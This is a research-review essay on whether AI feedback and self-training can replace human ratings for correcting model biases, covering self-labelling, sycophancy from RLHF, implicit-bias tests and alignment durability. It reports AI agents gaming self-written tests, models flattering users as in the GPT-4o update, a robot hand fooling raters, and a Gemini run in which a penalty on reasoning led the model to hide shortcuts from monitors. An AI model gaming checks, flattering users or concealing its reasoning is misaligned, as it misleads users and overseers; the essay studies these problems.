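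The theory suggests that self-labelling is unlikely to remove biases learned in pretraining. A model that links nurses with women probably makes related errors about secretaries, engineers and chief executives, and training on these errors would push the weights in a common direction. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues expect self-labelling to fail on widely shared misconceptions, although they tested it only on maths.

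*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that adding a modest number of correct labels to majority-vote training made collapse much less severe when the labels went to well-chosen examples that the model had labelled wrongly. Finding those examples is difficult, because the selection rule that worked best was an "oracle", a benchmark for what ideal selection could achieve. The tasks were maths and logic problems, so labelling the chosen examples requires only an answer key.

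### Learning to debias from a labelled start

Feng and colleagues combined outside labels with self-training in a method that targets stereotypes. By their count, it uses 20,000 annotated examples. They took 10,000 questions from BBQ, which has an answer key, and added reasoning written by GPT-4o. They trained the model to answer without bias and to correct biased answers, then to prefer the unbiased continuation from the point where a stereotype enters its reasoning.

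The model then went through two rounds of self-training on 5,000 unlabelled questions. The procedure forced it to begin with a stereotyped step and then had it revise its answer several times. If the conclusion stopped changing, the model learned to prefer the final version to the biased one. The model didn't have to discover the bias, because the procedure had introduced it.

Most of the improvement in both models came from the stages that used labelled examples. Those stages raised Qwen3-8B's average on eight tests from 77.5 to 80.8, and two rounds of self-training then raised it to 81.3 and 81.7. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 52.3 to 80.8 after the labelled stages, then to 81.3 and 81.4 after the two rounds of self-training.

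Self-training produced only a small gain, partly because Qwen already scored over 97% on two of the tests. Nearly all of the gain came from two others, a test on approving loans and CrowS-Pairs. On CrowS-Pairs, the labelled stages had slightly lowered Qwen's score, from 68.8 to 67.8, and self-training raised it to 71.2. Self-training may therefore have helped the model apply what it learned from BBQ to stereotypes in a different format. The gain also depended on discarding answers that kept changing, because without that filter the model got worse with each round.

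### Agents that write their own tests

A model can also improve without any change to its weights, by rewriting a program it uses. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using seven language models and five Atari video games. Each model worked as an agent, editing and running files over ten rounds. It wrote both a program to play the game and the tests meant to check whether the program was any good.

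In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests. In actual games, 15 of the 35 did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests for all five games, yet its Seaquest program scored 0 in the actual game, where random play averages 68.4, and its Pong program got the lowest possible score. Requiring the agents to make their tests stricter, or to show that their programs beat a trivial one, didn't reliably help.

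Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit. A program tested each new version in situations the agent never saw, compared its score with the current version's, and told the agent only whether it had accepted the change. On the game Breakout, this raised the final score for all six models tested, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0, about the level of a human player. Telling the agents their audit scores never improved the average result and usually made it worse, perhaps because the agents began tailoring their programs to the audit.

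Only part of this gain came from outside information. In a smaller comparison that gave every method the same number of attempts, the average Breakout score was 7.7 with no safeguard, 13.9 when the agent used its own tests to decide whether to keep a change or restore the previous version, and 15.4 with the audit. Much of the benefit therefore came from not discarding a good program.

The audit required a game with a score but no human ratings. It could still accept a worse version of the model. In one run, it accepted a new version whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, but whose score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

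## What human feedback corrects and what it adds

A program could audit the game-playing agents because Breakout keeps a score. There is no such score for how kind, fair or clear an answer is, so developers usually ask people to rate these qualities. In the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer". Whether a machine could replace the raters depends on why developers ask people for ratings.

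### Why ask people?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to look at, give evidence, or have authority to decide. The role determines how a developer should respond when a rater disagrees. A developer who only wants an extension of their own judgment can overrule the rater. If the rating is evidence, the developer has a reason to reconsider. If the raters have authority, the developer should accept their decision even while thinking it mistaken, as people accept the result of a vote.

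Extension is the easiest role for a machine to take over. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a rough cut-off for hiring raters. A model that reproduced their judgments as well as the raters did could have done the same job. Constitutional AI already works partly this way, since developers write the principles and a model applies them.

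Whether the evidence for correcting a bias has to come from people depends on the question. A developer can check a medication dose against a reference work or a clinical trial, which is better evidence than most raters' opinions. But what a community finds offensive is a fact about people, so the information has to come from people at some point. A model can guess it from pretraining text, but someone has to check the guess against a real sample of that community. Coyne adds that disagreement is part of the evidence. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, a majority vote records only that it is acceptable.

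A model can't supply the authority that human feedback can have, because that authority depends on who the raters are. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The question has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in whether the assistant gives it. Raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the company agrees to be bound by their judgments. Most crowdworkers aren't representative, and their judgments don't bind anyone.

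People can give a standard its authority without rating a model's outputs. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles and a model applies them. People are indispensable when the standard is their own views or consent, but they can often provide these through a survey or written rules. The argument's last premise requires much more, because it calls for human feedback on the model's answers.

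Coyne also finds that many projects never tell raters which role they have. A rater asked whether an answer is "harmless" may apply company policy, personal opinion or a guess at what most people think, and the reward model learns a mixture of all three.

### Human and AI ratings compared

The best-known direct comparison is by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on three tasks, once with human labels and once with labels from a much larger PaLM 2. Human evaluators then judged the results:

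| | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Evaluators chose the model trained on AI feedback over the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so neither kind of feedback had a clear advantage. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone.

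Even when the labelling model was smaller, the same size as the model in training, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another version, a model scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, the scorer was an exact copy of the starting model, and people preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time, so a model can improve using only its own judgment.

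However, these tests measured what evaluators liked. If people share a bias with the model, a biased answer counts as good. Both kinds of feedback also made answers longer. After correcting for length, the gains on these tasks remained, but neither method gave a meaningful improvement on a fourth dataset.

AI feedback has also done well on average in more recent studies. For example, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant on a model's own labels, and it roughly matched one trained on human labels. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes findings that AI feedback sometimes made models more harmless but less correct, which led researchers to suggest combining human and AI feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude in their statistical review of RLHF that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but that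 a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the model learns.

### Are people noisy and machines biased?

Lambert's textbook, published by Manning, gives a rule of thumb that "human data is high-noise and low-bias", while AI-generated preferences are the opposite. If this were generally true, it would be a strong argument for human feedback. Suppose people rate answers out of ten with no systematic bias and a standard deviation of 2, while a model's ratings are always half a point too high. The average rating from *n* people has an expected squared error of 4/*n*, compared with 0.25 for the model. The model is therefore more accurate than a panel of fewer than 16 people and less accurate than a panel of more than 16. But if the people's ratings are also half a point too high on average, the model is more accurate than a panel of any size.

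So the argument depends on whether people share a bias. *ABC-Align* (2026) assumes they don't. In its simulation, human labels are the true reward plus random noise, while the AI teacher's reward is biased in a fixed direction. This is reasonable for testing a method of correcting AI labels, but it isn't evidence about whether real people share a bias.

Real raters share biases. They have favoured wordy and structured answers, and Anthropic's early raters rewarded evasive ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Those who viewed AI more favourably left more wrong labels uncorrected, even though the task had objectively right answers. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that biases of this kind can be detected in preference data. Its method estimates how much each label affects the reward model, and these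 estimates can help guide non-expert labellers towards expert judgments.

Working conditions could add another bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers, such as more emotionally validating ones. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet. But they are right that averaging the ratings would not remove such a shift if stress pushed most raters in the same direction, even if each rater worked alone.

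AI feedback isn't always consistent, either. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) warns that AI-generated preferences may be noisier than human ones. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers influenced their AI labellers, especially the small ones, so they had to average the judgments from both orders.

Systematic rating errors also do more damage in training than random ones. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a small model to predict simulated human ratings from the scores of several judges, then corrupted some of the ratings. The model performed fairly well when the corrupted ratings varied at random, but much less well when raters were consistently too generous or too harsh, or used only part of the scale.

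Whether human ratings are biased also depends on what they are meant to measure. A representative sample of a group's ratings is, by definition, close to unbiased as a measure of what the group likes, but it can still be biased as a measure of truth. Raters who believe that people use a tenth of their brains will reward answers that repeat the myth, and hiring more raters who share that belief won't help. The rule of thumb fits tone and taste reasonably well, but not the false beliefs that models and people have both learned from the same culture.

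### How ratings can teach a model to agree

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a bias in ratings becomes a bias in behaviour. Take a message in which the user expresses a false belief, and suppose that every answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. The derivation needs three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the starting model, the one that enters RLHF, agrees.
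- *r* is the reward model's score for an answer.
- β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

As in the earlier formula for RLHF, the ideal result of training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Let *M*₁ be the average of exp(β*r*) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and *M*₀ the average over its correcting answers. After training,

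probability of agreeing = *pM*₁ / [*pM*₁ + (1 − *p*)*M*₀].

Subtracting *p* gives the change:

change = *p*(1 − *p*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀) / [*pM*₁ + (1 − *p*)*M*₀].

Everything here is positive except possibly *M*₁ − *M*₀, so agreement rises exactly when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀. When β is small, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change is roughly

β · *p*(1 − *p*) · (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers).

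Light training therefore moves the model towards agreement whenever its agreeing answers score higher on average.

The reward model's scores come from the raters' choices. Suppose raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to 29%, and training with β = 4 raises it to 65%, which turns a mild preference among raters into the model's usual behaviour.

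The average score may not predict the effect of stronger training. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten scores 3 and the others score 0, while every correcting answer scores 0.5. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so light training reduces agreement. But with stronger training, at β = 1, the rare high scores dominate *M*₁, and agreement rises from 20% to 31%.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also matters, because RLHF has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. In OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues saw the largest rise in a related behaviour during training on example conversations, before any preference training. Ratings can't have caused that rise, but they could amplify it.

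To see how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions, such as a wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

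The same reward model can increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. These results don't show how much of the bias came from human raters, because the experiment scored answers with finished reward models and didn't include individual judgments. The model was also instructed to agree or correct, and the answers it writes without such instructions might score differently.

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty to stop the drift. Developers subtract an amount λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

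λ = (1/β) · ln(*M*₁/*M*₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the example with a gap of 0.5, λ is also 0.5, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that this changes the result of RLHF less than any other way of preventing a rise. It doesn't remove the 20% that was there at the start.

They have not trained a model with this exact penalty, but they cite 2024 work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when selecting answers. The method needs a detector for agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also needs outside information about which of the user's beliefs are false, which could come from a reference source instead of a rater.

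### The GPT-4o update

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, because someone with a false belief will tend to like an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect such ratings.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

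OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This early assessment covers several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

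OpenAI also gathered human feedback before release, and it was mixed. The model did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

So human feedback probably helped cause the model's sycophancy, and the only warning came from human testers. The testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, while a user pressing thumbs-up only has to like the answer. The remedies included a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI can now run on every release without asking users anything.

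### Yudkowsky's argument about raters

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a more drastic conclusion from rater error in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People make regular, predictable errors, so a model that predicts their ratings perfectly has to predict the errors too. A powerful system that maximises those ratings will then seek out whatever makes people err in its favour, which could include deceiving or manipulating them. Yudkowsky thinks a system that did this perfectly would kill the raters.

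Neural networks can tolerate many random labelling errors. Researchers have trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with twenty wrong labels for every right one. This does not fully answer Yudkowsky's argument, which is about systematic errors. Those did far more damage than random ones in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

RLHF adjusts a pretrained model to raise its ratings, but it penalises large departures from that model and stops short of maximising ratings. In a 2020 experiment on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues gradually weakened the penalty. The reward model's scores kept rising, but human ratings of the summaries improved at first and then fell. Moderate training on an imperfect signal was therefore useful, and the researchers could tell from fresh human ratings when it had gone too far, because people can recognise a bad summary.

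This check fails if raters can't see the fault. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters. The hand learned from ratings alone, with no pretraining on human text, so the experiment may exaggerate the risk for language models. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists raters' ability to recognise good performance among the strong assumptions behind RLHF, and this assumption gets harder to satisfy as models take on work that their raters couldn't do.

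The sycophancy results support Yudkowsky's premise that models learn raters' systematic errors. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix those errors. The results don't establish his conclusion that learning them would be lethal, which depends on how hard a system optimises and whether anyone can still correct it. OpenAI noticed its mistake within days and restored the old model. Yudkowsky is concerned with systems so capable that developers get only one try, and he grants that people could solve the problem with unlimited retries.

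### When a model gets the right feedback and doesn't use it

All of this assumes that a model will learn from a good signal. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often kept their wrong answers even after targeted criticism from a model that had access to the right ones. The study ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning, and the cause is still unknown. Changing how answers were sampled helped only modestly.

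Written criticism can be unclear, however, so some of the fault may lie in the feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed this possibility. They gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program could check, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, for example that the text was 12 words too long. Each model could revise up to eight times. The table shows how often some of them met all the requirements:

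| Model | Exact length | Required words in set places | Sentence count with other limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

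The best models have almost no difficulty with this kind of feedback, while many others often fail. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since the small Llama model beat the much larger Qwen3 32B on exact length. Differences in their first drafts don't explain it either, because Llama succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than three other small models when all four revised identical drafts.

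One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when told to cut up to ten words or add up to twenty. When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier conversation helped some of them stop repeating themselves but did not reliably improve the final result.

A program supplied all of this feedback and was never wrong, so human feedback could not have been more accurate. Weaker models were limited by their ability to act on the correction. The best models' near-perfect scores are encouraging, but following a word limit doesn't conflict with anything a model learned in pretraining. Models might follow a correction to a stereotype less readily because it does conflict with what they learned. The experiment also tested only revision within a conversation, not training.

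### Signals that need few people

Developers already train models on automatic signals wherever they can. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026) finds that RLHF remains the main method for aligning models with human preferences, while rewards from automatic checkers have significantly improved reasoning.

Customer service falls between these cases. A program can verify that a refund went through, but not that a whole conversation went well. The system described in *CARE*, which handles food-delivery complaints in seven regions, combines several signals:

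1. The current model talks to customers, and a stronger model from another company inspects the conversations for failures. Further reviews have to confirm each one.
2. The stronger model works out whether the customer-service model or something else, such as a faulty tool, caused the failure. Engineers repair the tools.
3. If the customer-service model was at fault, the stronger model finds the first wrong decision and writes a repair, which the system verifies.
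4. The customer-service model makes that decision again, and training moves it towards the choices of a copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the repair.
5. A new version has to match the current one in simulated cases and inspections, then hold up in a comparison with real customers. A person makes the final decision to release it.

In the simulated cases, a program checks what happened to the order, so a model gets no credit for just claiming to have issued a refund.

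Over five rounds, the share of the customer-service model's conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace. The 1.97% is probably somewhat too low, because an outside model both ran the inspections and wrote the repairs, and the customer-service model may have learned that model's standards. Accuracy in the simulated cases rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's. Customer satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, which is useful separate evidence, although OpenAI has also been misled by user satisfaction.

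How the model learned from the repairs mattered a great deal. Ordinary fine-tuning on them made training collapse. Preference training taught the model to pass customers to a human immediately, and it then handled only 15.1% of the simulated cases correctly.

CARE does not need people to rate thousands of answers in order to improve, but it still depends on people and outside models. Employees write the policies, settle some unclear cases and approve releases. Every check in the system uses company policy as its standard, so if a refund rule treated some customers unfairly, the checks would reward the model for following it. The inspections could also miss a bias that the inspecting model shared with the customer-service model.

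For the résumés in the hiring example, a measurement would work better than raters. A rater who sees one or two résumés at a time can't detect the age gap, and may think that older men look more qualified. A program can compare the average ages with the census. The bias in the model's scores is harder to correct, because the census doesn't record how good a résumé is. A developer could check the scores against records of later job performance, but these often consist of managers' ratings, which may have the same bias.

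For other biases, such as presuming that a nurse is a woman, no measurement can determine what the model should do instead. People have to set that standard, though they could do so once, in a written rule.

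## Indirect tests of whether a bias is removed or hidden

Suppose a developer writes a rule against presuming that nurses are women, trains a model to follow it, and then asks the model whether all nurses are women. It answers no. In its next story about a hospital, it may still call the nurse "she". Whether training has removed the bias depends on what "removed" means, and there are at least four possibilities:

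1. The model rejects the stereotype when someone asks about it directly.
2. The stereotype doesn't affect the model's answers in tasks that never mention it.
3. The model's internal activity no longer contains the association.
4. The bias stays away when developers later train the model on something else.

A model has an implicit bias if it no longer states a stereotype but is still biased in other ways. Human raters and judge models both evaluate a model's outputs, so feedback from either could stop the model from stating a stereotype without removing the implicit bias.

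### Adapting a psychological test

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure implicit bias in people. People sort faces and words as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share the other with unpleasant words. Then the pairings switch. People tend to respond more slowly when a pairing goes against a common association.

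Most versions for language models look at choices instead of speed. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used one that earlier researchers had developed. In a typical item, the prompt lists 14 words in random order, including "salary", "wedding", "office" and "children", and asks the model to write either "Ben" or "Julia" after each. Seven of the words are about careers and seven about family. The score is

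share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1.

If the model gives Ben six of the seven career words and Julia five of the seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.57. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the stereotype, and −1 is a perfect reversal. A model that writes "Ben" after every word scores 0.

The prompt doesn't mention sex or stereotypes, but it also gives the model little other basis for matching words to names. The words fall into two obvious groups, so a tidy answer assigns one of the two names to each group and scores either 1 or −1. A model with only a slight preference for the stereotyped arrangement could choose it nearly every time. The score is therefore better evidence of the direction of a model's preference than of its strength.

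### More bias after post-training

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025; not the group that modelled the gap between solver and verifier) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. In direct prompts, they asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In indirect prompts, they asked it to match the same words.

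| | Base model | Post-trained model | Unbiased score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Matches "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training had almost eliminated the bias in the first sense and increased it in the second.

The increase may not mean that the association got much stronger. Both of the base model's scores are fairly close to chance, so post-training may have made the answers more consistent and brought out a latent bias of the kind Itzhak and colleagues proposed. Sun and colleagues also turned off random sampling, so even a small preference could produce the same answer every time.

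It is also unclear how much of this bias is about race, since "black" and "white" are also colours. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time, less often than chance. When the prompt indicated that the words were colours, it gave that answer 93.6% of the time. The model may be linking the colour black with bad things, as in phrases like "a black mood". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. This is reasonable for judging answers that users will see, but it makes the results weaker evidence that the model is prejudiced against Black people.

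### Inside the model

To find out how the model reads these words, Sun and colleagues examined the smaller Llama 3 8B:

1. They ran a word-association prompt and recorded the model's internal activity at the word "black" or "white".
2. They gave the model a new question, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour, and inserted the recorded activity at the blank.
3. They measured how far this raised the probability of the answer "color" and subtracted the rise for "race".

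A positive score means that the model represented the word more as a colour than as a race. The post-trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 it scored when the prompt was explicitly about colours. It scored −0.345 with racially distinctive names, so it could represent race when the context was clear. The base model scored −0.022, which suggests that it represented both meanings. Sun and colleagues propose that post-training gave the model safeguards against racist answers that activate only when the model represents race.

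If so, strengthening the model's representation of race should reduce the bias, and it did. Replacing the activity at "black" and "white" with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the rate of stereotyped matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers, where the model's processing begins. Fine-tuning those layers on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial lowered the rate to 42.3%. The fine-tuning also reduced stereotyped answers on BBQ, the stereotype test described earlier, from 46.5% to 26.4%.

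These results suggest a problem with removing a bias from a model's internal activity. A model may need a concept of race to detect that an answer is racist, so erasing the concept could leave the bias in place and make the model unable to detect it.

One weakness of this explanation is that its internal evidence comes from the post-trained 8B model, which didn't show the contrast between direct and indirect answers seen in the 70B model. The 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct prompts. The fine-tuning examples also included statements about racial discrimination at work, which may have taught the model more than a second meaning of "black". When the fine-tuning covered all layers, 16.8% of responses gave no clear answer, compared with 3.7% when it covered only the early layers.

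### Does reasoning remove implicit bias?

Apsel and Jones tested whether models show less implicit bias when they reason before answering. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times. Each cell gives the average score without reasoning, then with it:

| Association | GPT-4.1 / o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Black" with guilt | 0.998 / 0.094 | 0.978 / 0.160 | 0.998 / 0.998 |
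| Men with careers, women with family | 0.989 / 0.225 | 0.995 / 0.028 | 0.813 / 0.691 |
| "Dark" with unpleasant words | 0.998 / 0.973 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.978 / 0.998 |
| "Old" with unpleasant words | 0.467 / 0.752 | 0.904 / 0.887 | 0.868 / 0.104 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.413 / 0.130 | 0.589 / 0.181 | 0.519 / 0.491 |

The Claude comparison is the best evidence that reasoning can help, because it tests the same model with reasoning on and off. The GPT figures compare two different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference. Gemini's average barely changed, although its score on age fell steeply.

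The study also reports no effect for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.462 and 0.461. This result provides almost no evidence about reasoning, because Llama probably didn't write any out. It has no reasoning setting, so the prompt instructed it to think step by step, but also not to include any additional text.

Claude's average score also makes its improvement look larger than it was, because a reversed stereotype lowers the average. On body weight, for example, Claude's score went from −0.131 to −0.719, which means it mostly matched "thin" with unpleasant words. Claude's average distance from zero, which ignores the direction of the bias, fell from 0.61 to 0.32. That is a 47% reduction, compared with 69% for the average score.

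Claude reduced its bias without any outside information while answering. This is evidence against the premise that a model's judgments must share the errors of its first answers. But the bias returns when reasoning is off, so the association is still in the weights.

A second experiment used words such as "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral even though "cause" tends to appear near bad things and "restore" near good ones. The models had learned these associations too, and reasoning did not reduce them. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning helps some models apply values they learned in training, and that these values cover stereotypes but not the associations of ordinary words. Those values may have come partly from human feedback. The lack of improvement on "dark" and "light" also fits the account by Sun and colleagues, since those words have common meanings unrelated to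 race.

In a September 2025 preprint, Lee and Lai told five reasoning models to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the other way round, and then gave them a name such as Steve. The instruction determines the right answer, so they measured how many reasoning tokens the models used to reach it, rather than which answer they chose. This is closer to the reaction times in the human test. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026.

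Across ten tests, OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against a common association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern on most tests. But on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype.

Using more tokens isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice, since all five models also did so when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Claude's reasoning also often identified the test. The abbreviation "IAT" appeared in it 1,672 times, compared with seven times in DeepSeek-R1's. A model that recognises a test for bias may behave differently in ordinary use, although Lee and Lai found that recognition didn't explain the differences in token counts.

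The two studies are compatible, but neither confirms the other, because Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning changes a model's answers, while Lee and Lai never turned reasoning off. A model could use more reasoning to go against a stereotype and still give an unbiased answer, which would fit both o3-mini's extra tokens and o3's lower bias scores.

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce implicit bias, which was present in all ten models they tested.

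### Do word associations predict decisions?

One objection to all these tests is that people don't use language models to match names with nouns, and a model that links "Julia" with "wedding" could still assess Julia's job application fairly. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about the human test for years. Apsel and Jones caution that a lower score may mean that a model has become fairer, or only that it does better on that particular task.

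Some evidence links implicit associations to biased decisions. Jia and colleagues found that stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks, and Lee and Lai cite an earlier study in which word-association scores correlated with biased decisions. But a statistically significant correlation can be too weak to predict what a particular model will do in a particular job.

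In the hiring example, a developer who relied on the word tests would have expected older applicants to score lower, because GPT-4.1 and o3 both tended to match "old" with unpleasant words. Yet when Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score résumés, the scores rose with age. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, and associating youth with pleasant words is different from rating young people as better qualified.

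Decision tests can also find biases that a list of words would miss. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Hofmann and colleagues, which reports that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. For hiring, swapping the names on résumés is a more direct test than word association. A word-association test is easier to run and can reveal bias that direct questions miss, but a good score doesn't show that the model's decisions are fair.

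### When training hides the evidence

Penalising a model for expressing a bias may stop it from expressing the bias without removing the bias itself. Google has reported a parallel case that involves shortcuts rather than social bias. A shortcut is a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that works only on the test cases. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

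*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of a small training run that was not part of any released model, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

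Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. A hiring model could likewise stop mentioning an applicant's sex in its reasoning but still use it. Human raters who penalised such mentions could cause this as easily as a judge model could. Comparing the scores of matched résumés avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the model's stated reasons.

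### Drift back towards pretraining

Even if a bias disappears from a model's decisions, it could return when the model is trained further, as companies often do with their own data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that such fine-tuning tends to undo post-training more than pretraining, because pretraining uses far more data. They call this tendency *elasticity* and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the more thoroughly a model has been aligned, the faster it returns to its original behaviour when later training pushes against the alignment.

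Their theorem treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. Let *D*₁ be the pretraining data and *D*₂ the much smaller post-training data. When developers add a small new dataset, the model gets worse at compressing both, and

rate of loss on *D*₂ ≈ (size of *D*₁ / size of *D*₂) × rate of loss on *D*₁,

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger, the new data do roughly 1,000 times as much damage to what the model learned in post-training. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker one stretches further.

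The theorem assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, so it leaves out the order of training. In practice, post-training comes after pretraining, which could make the effects of post-training more or less durable than the formula predicts.

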